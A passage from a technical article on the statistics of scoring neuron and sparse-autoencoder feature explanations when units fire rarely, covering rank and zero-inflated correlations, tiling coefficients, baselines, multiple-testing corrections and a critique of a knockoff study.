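Using SigLIP as the prior could also favour explanations that SigLIP helped to produce. The best method in the study, Linear Explanations, uses SigLIP's labels to find its concepts. On a vision transformer in the 2025 version, it scored 0.15 with the same prior for every image and 0.24 with SigLIP's prior. Second-placed CLIP-Dissect rose from 0.12 to 0.19. SigLIP's prior therefore widened the lead from 0.03 to 0.05, but it doesn't explain why Linear Explanations came first, since that method led with either prior.

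The best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2 in the final study. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that this is partly because the language-model methods describe only the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too specific for the rest of a neuron's range.

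## Statistical corrections for rarely active neurons

Importance sampling changes which inputs are used to compute a score. Other corrections change which units a researcher scores, how the score treats zeros and extreme values, or how high the score must be to count as a finding. Correcting one error often leaves others in place or makes them worse.

### Minimum-firing filters

A minimum-firing filter drops every unit that fires on too few inputs. It takes almost no compute, and it removes both undefined scores and perfect scores that come from a single shared firing. But it also removes units that fire rarely but reliably.

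The threshold can be a firing rate or a number of firings. A rate threshold of 0.1 percent discards a unit that fires on one input in 10,000, however large the probe set is. A threshold of 100 firings discards the same unit from a probe set of 10,000 inputs but keeps it in a probe set of ten million. A threshold on the number of firings is easier to justify, because the reliability of a score depends on that number. With either kind, whether a unit near the threshold passes depends on the sample. A unit that fires six times on average meets a threshold of six firings in only 55 percent of samples (author's calculation), so two researchers with different samples will keep different units.

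Neuroscientists use such filters too. *A subset of ipRGCs regulates both maturation of the circadian clock*, a study of the mouse retina, marks units for removal if they fire fewer than 150 spikes in ten minutes (0.25 per second). In that study, a low rate indicates poor contact between the electrode and the tissue. Artificial networks are recorded without electrodes, so a low firing rate is no reason to distrust the recording.

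Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, filters by average activation instead. Of the 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, he keeps the 512 with the highest mean absolute activation. For an on-off unit this mean is ph, the firing rate times the activation when it fires, so the filter favours units that fire often. One feature that passed fires on 5.2 percent of inputs and averages 3.1 when active. The feature he later ranked first fires on 74 percent of inputs but averages only 0.26 when active. If the rarer feature fired just as strongly but on only 0.1 percent of inputs, its mean would be 0.003, about a thirtieth of the lowest mean among his ten top-ranked features (author's calculation). Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features.

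### Rank correlation

Spearman correlation replaces every value with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. This prevents outliers from dominating the result, since an activation of 3,000 counts only as the highest rank. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, two well-known studies of SAE features, Bricken et al. (2023) and Templeton et al. (2024), scored explanations with Spearman correlation on top-and-random samples.

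For a unit that rarely fires, the ranks create a new ceiling. Suppose that the activations are continuous, without ties, and that a concept is present on a fraction p of inputs. If we scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, they have a standard deviation of 1/√12. The unit can do no better than to put all inputs with the concept at the top. Their average rank is then 1 − p/2, and that of the others is (1 − p)/2. The gap is ½ whatever the value of p, and the point-biserial formula gives (author's derivation)

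$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{1/2}{1/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The highest possible rank correlation is 0.87 for a concept present on half of the inputs, but only 0.055 for one present on 0.1 percent. In the second case, 99.9 percent of the ranks describe the order among inactive inputs. For a GELU neuron, the difference between −0.00001 and −0.00002 therefore matters as much as any other step in rank, although it is unrelated to the concept. Top-and-random sampling raises the maximum back to 0.87 by making half of the sample active, but it then fails to reject overly broad explanations.

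Spearman correlation changes greatly when silent activations are exactly zero. After ReLU, or in an SAE, all silent inputs are tied, and most software gives tied inputs their average rank. A unit that fires on exactly the 0.1 percent of inputs with the concept then has a Spearman correlation of practically 1 (author's calculation). If its silent activations were tiny nonzero numbers instead, the same unit could score 0.055. For neurons with a smooth nonlinearity, it makes sense to set all activations below a firing threshold to zero before ranking them.

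### Coefficients for data with many zeros

The activations of a ReLU unit, like insurance claims and rainfall, include many exact zeros and a continuous range of positive values. Statisticians call such data zero-inflated. Pimentel proposed versions of Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients for them in a doctoral dissertation. In *Association of zero-inflated continuous variables*, Pimentel, Niewiadomska-Bugaj and Wang (2015) report that the classical estimator of Kendall's coefficient is biased on such data and that their estimator is less biased.

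Kendall's coefficient τ compares two inputs drawn at random. The pair is concordant if the input with the higher activation in one unit also has the higher activation in the other, and discordant if the order is reversed. τ is the probability of a concordant pair minus that of a discordant pair. When both units are usually silent, most pairs are tied and count as neither. Pimentel and colleagues separate the zeros from the positive values:

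$$\tau=p_{11}^2\,\tau_{11}+2(p_{00}p_{11}-p_{01}p_{10})+2p_{11}\left[p_{10}(1-2g_1)+p_{01}(1-2g_2)\right]$$

Here p₁₁ is the fraction of inputs on which both units fire, p₀₀ is the fraction on which neither fires, p₁₀ is the fraction on which only the first fires, and p₀₁ is the fraction on which only the second fires. τ₁₁ is Kendall's coefficient on the inputs where both fire. g₁ is the probability that the first unit activates more strongly on a random input where it fires alone than on a random input where both fire, and g₂ is the same for the second unit. The middle term measures whether the units fire on the same inputs, and the other two measure how strongly they fire.

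The coefficient still can't reach 1. Denuit and Mesfioui (2017), in *Bounds on Kendall's tau for zero-inflated continuous variables*, prove that its upper bound depends only on the share of zeros in the variable that has more of them. If p is the lower of the two firing rates, the bound is 1 − (1 − p)². In their example of Danish fire losses, the estimate was 0.26 and the bound was 0.49, so they advise comparing the estimate with about 0.5 instead of 1.

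*Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding ceiling for Spearman's coefficient, 1 − (1 − p)³. It also corrects Pimentel's formula for that coefficient, which did not account for whether one unit fires more strongly when the other fires too. If one unit fires on 10 percent of inputs and another fires only on the 0.1 percent of inputs where the first is most active, the old formula gives 0.0027 and the corrected one gives 0.0030 (author's calculation).

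The table compares these ceilings with the one for continuous activations (author's calculation).

| Firing rate or concept frequency p | Spearman, continuous activation and yes-or-no label | Zero-inflated Spearman | Zero-inflated Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |

A raw value in the last two columns is hard to interpret until we divide it by its ceiling. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, applied their method to the insurance claims of 40,284 Spanish customers, of whom 94 percent had no motor claim and 91 percent had no homeowner claim. The coefficient was 0.0031 and the ceiling was 0.17, so the association is weak even relative to its ceiling, at about 2 percent.

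For activations, the benefit over ordinary software is modest. The usual Spearman correlation with average ranks equals the zero-inflated coefficient divided by √(m₁m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are 1 − (1 − p)³ for each unit's own firing rate p (author's derivation). If two units fire equally often, dividing by √(m₁m₂) is the same as dividing by the ceiling. If they fire on 0.1 and 10 percent of inputs, the usual Spearman correlation cannot exceed 0.105, almost the same limit as for Pearson correlation. Dividing by the ceiling removes that limit, but it gives a perfect score to two units that each fire once, on the same input.

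Storing activations at low precision can create ties among the positive ones, and these ties require a further adjustment. *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) provides one for Kendall's coefficient.

The formula for τ also shows that a rarely active unit's activation strength contributes little to the total. If two units fire on the same 0.1 percent of inputs, reversing the order of one unit's activations on those inputs lowers the score by only 0.1 percent (author's calculation).

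### Scoring whether a unit fires

Strength hardly affects a combined score, so it is clearer to score firing and strength separately. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) suit firing, and both passed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, but neither has a fixed value for an unrelated unit. If a unit fires on a fraction p of inputs and an unrelated concept is present on a fraction q, their F1 is 2pq/(p + q). A unit that fires on 30 percent of inputs therefore gets 0.15 for an unrelated concept present on 10 percent, while a unit that fires on 0.2 percent, and only when that concept is present, gets 0.04 (author's calculation). When the label is used to predict the unit's firing, the AUPRC of an unrelated label is about p, the unit's firing rate.

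Neuroscience has a measure of joint firing that is zero for unrelated neurons at any firing rate. Cutts and Eglen introduced the spike time tiling coefficient in 2014. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* defines it as the average of two terms:

$$STTC=\frac{f(P_A,T_B)+f(P_B,T_A)}{2},\qquad f(P,T)=\frac{P-T}{1-PT}$$

P_A is the share of neuron A's spikes that fall within a short time Δt of a spike from neuron B. T_B is the share of the recording that lies within Δt of a spike from B, which is the overlap expected by chance. P_B and T_A are defined the same way, with the two neurons swapped. *Acute DOI exposure drives cortical hyperexcitability and functional network remodeling* uses the coefficient alongside Pearson correlation because the latter is sensitive to firing rates that change sharply between conditions.

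For a network that processes separate inputs, P_A becomes the share of A's firings on which B also fires, and T_B becomes B's firing rate. The dachshund unit fires on 0.1 percent of inputs, all of which contain a concept present in 10 percent of inputs. The first term is 1 and the second 0.009, so the coefficient is 0.50, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.095. But two units that each fire on 0.1 percent of inputs and share half of their firings also score 0.50 (author's calculation). Reporting the two terms separately would distinguish these cases. The coefficient ignores activation strength, so outliers don't affect it, but two units that each fire only once, on the same input, still score 1.

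The window Δt could be useful for text. For example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that fire on the token after a comma. A window of one token would match such a neuron to commas, whereas an ordinary correlation would miss the connection.

Interpretability researchers do not seem to have adopted the tiling coefficient as a standard measure. Oikarinen and colleagues' list of metrics used in earlier studies of neuron explanations includes neither this coefficient nor the zero-inflated ones.

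### Scoring only the inputs on which a unit fires

The other half of a two-part score uses only the inputs on which the unit fires. It can relate activation strength to another quantity or simply describe those inputs. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the second approach with SAEfarer, a tool for examining text classifiers. In one example, a model sorts news articles into four topics, and its SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which fire on each token. For each feature, the tool collects the articles in which the feature fires on at least one token and counts their predicted and true topics. A user can then rank features by measures such as the share of those articles that the model misclassified.

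Such a ranking ignores inputs on which a feature doesn't fire, so a low firing rate no longer lowers the score. But it also doesn't show how many inputs each score is based on. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of articles and 1,000 features fire on just two articles each, about ten of these features will have an error rate of 100 percent by chance (author's calculation). SAEfarer displays each feature's activation rate next to its error rate, which helps a careful user notice when a score is based on few inputs.

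Counting a feature as active in an article when it fires on just one token also favours long articles. A feature that fires at random on 0.1 percent of tokens would fire in 5 percent of articles with 50 tokens and in 39 percent of those with 500 (author's calculation). A feature could therefore look related to a topic because articles on that topic are long. Kerrigan and colleagues also want to exclude padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length.

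Restricting the data to inputs where a unit fires can even create a correlation that doesn't exist in the full data. Suppose two concepts occur independently, each on 10 percent of inputs, and the unit fires whenever at least one is present. Among the inputs where it fires, the correlation between the concepts is −0.90, because any input that lacks one concept must contain the other (author's calculation).

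The strength score may be undefined for a perfect detector, because the concept is present on every input that activates the unit and a constant label has no defined correlation with the activation. Even when the variable compared with the activation does vary, a correlation estimated from 20 firings has a standard error of about 0.2.

Kerrigan and colleagues name two further limits. Their rankings treat weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones tend to be noisier. For instance, one feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations concerned international conflict in general. The rankings also don't show whether a feature causally affects the classifier.

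### Shuffled and rotated baselines

A baseline shows how high a score would be without the relationship in question. The simplest baseline comes from repeatedly shuffling the pairing between activations and labels and recomputing the score. Shuffling preserves the unit's firing rate and extreme values, so the baseline reflects both. In the earlier example with 1,000 units per network that each fire once, shuffling one network's inputs would again produce perfect matches for about 95 units, which would show that the original matches were no better than chance.

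Shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same document are not, so a unit that fires throughout a few documents will look far more significant than it should. Shuffling whole documents avoids this. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* addresses a similar problem in spike recordings by moving each spike by a random amount, typically about 10 milliseconds. This removes precise coincidences in spike timing but preserves slow changes in firing rate.

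Some neuroscientists also subtract the baseline from the score. *Predicting in vitro single-neuron firing rates upon pharmacological perturbation* keeps a pair's tiling coefficient only if it is positive both before and after subtraction. It discards negative values because they were indistinguishable from those of artificial spike trains. Negative relationships between rarely active units are similarly hard to detect because two such units almost never fire together, even if they are unrelated.

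For matching neurons between networks, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses the random rotation described earlier as its baseline. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues computed it on 100 million tokens. The excess correlation of neuron i, averaged over M other models, is

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \tilde r_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

where r is the correlation with a real neuron of model m and r̃ the correlation with one of the mixtures of neurons that the rotation produces. This baseline corrects for signals that a whole layer shares. Suppose one signal, such as a response to the first token, accounts for half of every neuron's variance. Any two neurons would then have a correlation of 0.5 across models, but the best of 4,096 mixtures would reach about 0.68, so the excess would be negative. If the neurons in a layer are uncorrelated, the best mixture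 reaches only about 0.06, and the baseline hardly matters (author's calculation). As noted earlier, it doesn't remove chance matches between near-dead units.

The excess was above 0.5 for 4.16 percent of neurons in GPT2-small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, which is about the same share as in GPT2-medium. The researchers speculate that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but they consider the question open.

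The universal neurons fired less often than others in their layer. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very high, whereas those of the other neurons were roughly normally distributed. Their high correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, because even a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 10,000 times in this dataset. A rarely active neuron can evidently correlate highly with another that fires equally rarely. But the strongest activations contribute most to such a correlation, so it mainly reflects how well the two neurons match on those activations. For the 105 universal neurons that respond to the start of a text, a single position can account for much of the correlation.

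Gurnee and colleagues described neurons using several hundred yes-or-no tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. They scored each neuron on each test by the share of its activation variance that the answer explains. For a yes-or-no label, this share equals the squared Pearson correlation, so it is also capped when a neuron detects only part of a common category.

### Chance matches among thousands of features

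A search through many features will find some high correlations by chance. With 10,000 independent inputs, the correlation between a label and an unrelated feature that fires often has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Among 16,000 such features, about 800 would be significant at the 5 percent level, and the largest correlation would be around 0.04. With 1,000 inputs, the largest would be around 0.13. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 10,000 inputs a correlation would need to be about 0.047 to count as significant (author's calculation).

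This rule fails for near-dead features because their correlations are not normally distributed. Suppose a concept is present on 10 of 10,000 inputs and each of the 16,000 features fires on a single random input. Each feature then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on an input that contains the concept. Any feature that does has a correlation of 0.32 with the concept, almost seven times the Bonferroni threshold, even though about 16 such matches are expected by chance. For rarely active features, computing the exact probability of the overlap is safer.

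We can also use the exact probability to calculate the minimum number of firings a feature needs to pass. If all k firings fall inside a concept with frequency q, the probability is about qᵏ, which must be at most 0.05/16,000 under the Bonferroni correction.

| Frequency of the concept | Firings needed if all are inside the concept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2 |

This justifies a threshold for filtering out features that rarely fire, and the threshold depends on the label (author's calculation). A firing-rate cut-off such as 0.1 percent would discard many features that could meet this threshold.

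Shuffling can replace the exact calculation, but it would take at least 320,000 shuffles per feature to reach such a low probability. A method that takes less computation records the highest correlation of any feature in each shuffle and sets the threshold from the distribution of these maxima. In the example above, however, nearly every shuffle would contain a near-dead feature with a correlation of 0.32, and a common feature would have to exceed that to pass the threshold, so the near-dead features have to be removed first.

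### Knockoffs

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. Enkhbayar does this with knockoffs, which he believes no one had applied to SAE features before. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no information about the label beyond what the real features contain.

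Enkhbayar recorded his 512 features on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, each labelled as positive or negative. He generated a knockoff for each feature and trained a logistic regression on all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Each feature's statistic is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where β_j is the coefficient of the real feature and β̃_j that of its knockoff. For a useless feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The method selects all features with W at or above the smallest t for which

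$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. It follows that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower (author's calculation).

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The claim about the rest is too strong, since a feature can fail because the test lacks the power to detect it. A feature with a near-copy among the other features may also fail, because it adds little to what the copy provides. The method limits the share of false features to 10 percent only on average over many repetitions. This result comes from one random set of knockoffs, so more than 10 percent of these 129 features could be false, contrary to what the paper suggests.

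Rare firing creates a more serious problem. The guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs from a normal distribution. The feature that fires on 5.2 percent of sentences is zero on all the others, while its knockoff is nonzero on nearly every sentence, so the two are easy to tell apart. The 10 percent error rate is therefore a target that has not been established. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but also claims to need no assumption of normality. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled sentiment labels would be a useful check, because it should then select almost no features.

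Rare features can also weaken the test for common ones. As printed, the algorithm sets the correlation between a feature and its knockoff to 1 − s/v, where v is the feature's variance and s is the same for all features. Apart from a small constant added for stability, s cannot exceed twice the smallest variance in the set. If one nearly silent feature has a variance of 0.01, a common feature with a variance of 1 has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff (author's derivation), so the regression can hardly distinguish the feature from its knockoff. Scaling all features to equal variance would remove this problem, but not the mismatch in shape.

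The paper's other evidence adds little. The average W of selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W for rejected ones, but a threshold on W defines the two groups. The classifier's 77.4 percent accuracy was measured on its training sentences.

### Screening five units

An invented example shows how these corrections interact. A researcher looks for units that detect legal text, which makes up 1,000 of 10,000 inputs. The search covers 16,000 units, including the five below.

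The common unit, the rare unit and the near-dead unit each have one fixed activation when they fire, and the dead unit never fires. The outlier-driven unit has an activation of 1 on 2,950 inputs and 100 on another 50, all copies of the same legal disclaimer. The tiling coefficient uses P and T as defined above for separate inputs (author's calculation).

| Unit | Firings | Firings on legal text | Pearson | Spearman, average ranks | Tiling coefficient |
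|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4,000 | 700 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rare and strong | 20 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Near-dead | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Outlier-driven | 3,000 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |

Pearson correlation ranks the outlier-driven unit first, although that unit fires no more often on legal text than on other text. Requiring at least 100 firings would keep this unit and discard the rarely active one, which is the most precise detector of the five.

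Using ranks removes the outlier-driven unit but doesn't raise the rare one. The tiling coefficient moves the rare unit to the top, together with the near-dead unit. The exact test separates these two, because the rare unit's twenty firings would all land on legal text by chance with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, while the near-dead unit's single firing would do so 10 percent of the time. The six-firing filter from the table above also separates them, and it removes the dead unit.

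Shuffling individual inputs would not expose the outlier-driven unit, because 50 separate extreme values are very unlikely to all fall on legal text by chance. Keeping only one copy of the disclaimer lowers the unit's Pearson correlation to 0.02. The unit may still detect that specific disclaimer, but a search for legal text in general is not designed to find such detectors.

The common and the rare unit both pass the screening, but the evidence so far concerns only what activates them. Either could have an outgoing weight of zero or a backup that makes it redundant, so the researcher needs to ablate each one. The choice of inputs affects the result. Suppose ablation to zero lowers the network's "legal" score by 0.05 whenever the common unit fires and by 4 whenever the rare unit fires. Averaged over all 10,000 inputs, the effects are 0.02 and 0.008, so the common unit seems more important.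 On the inputs where each unit fires, the rare unit's effect is 80 times as large. Because the rare unit fired on only 20 inputs, which the screening already used, it is better to collect new legal texts that activate it and repeat the ablation on those.
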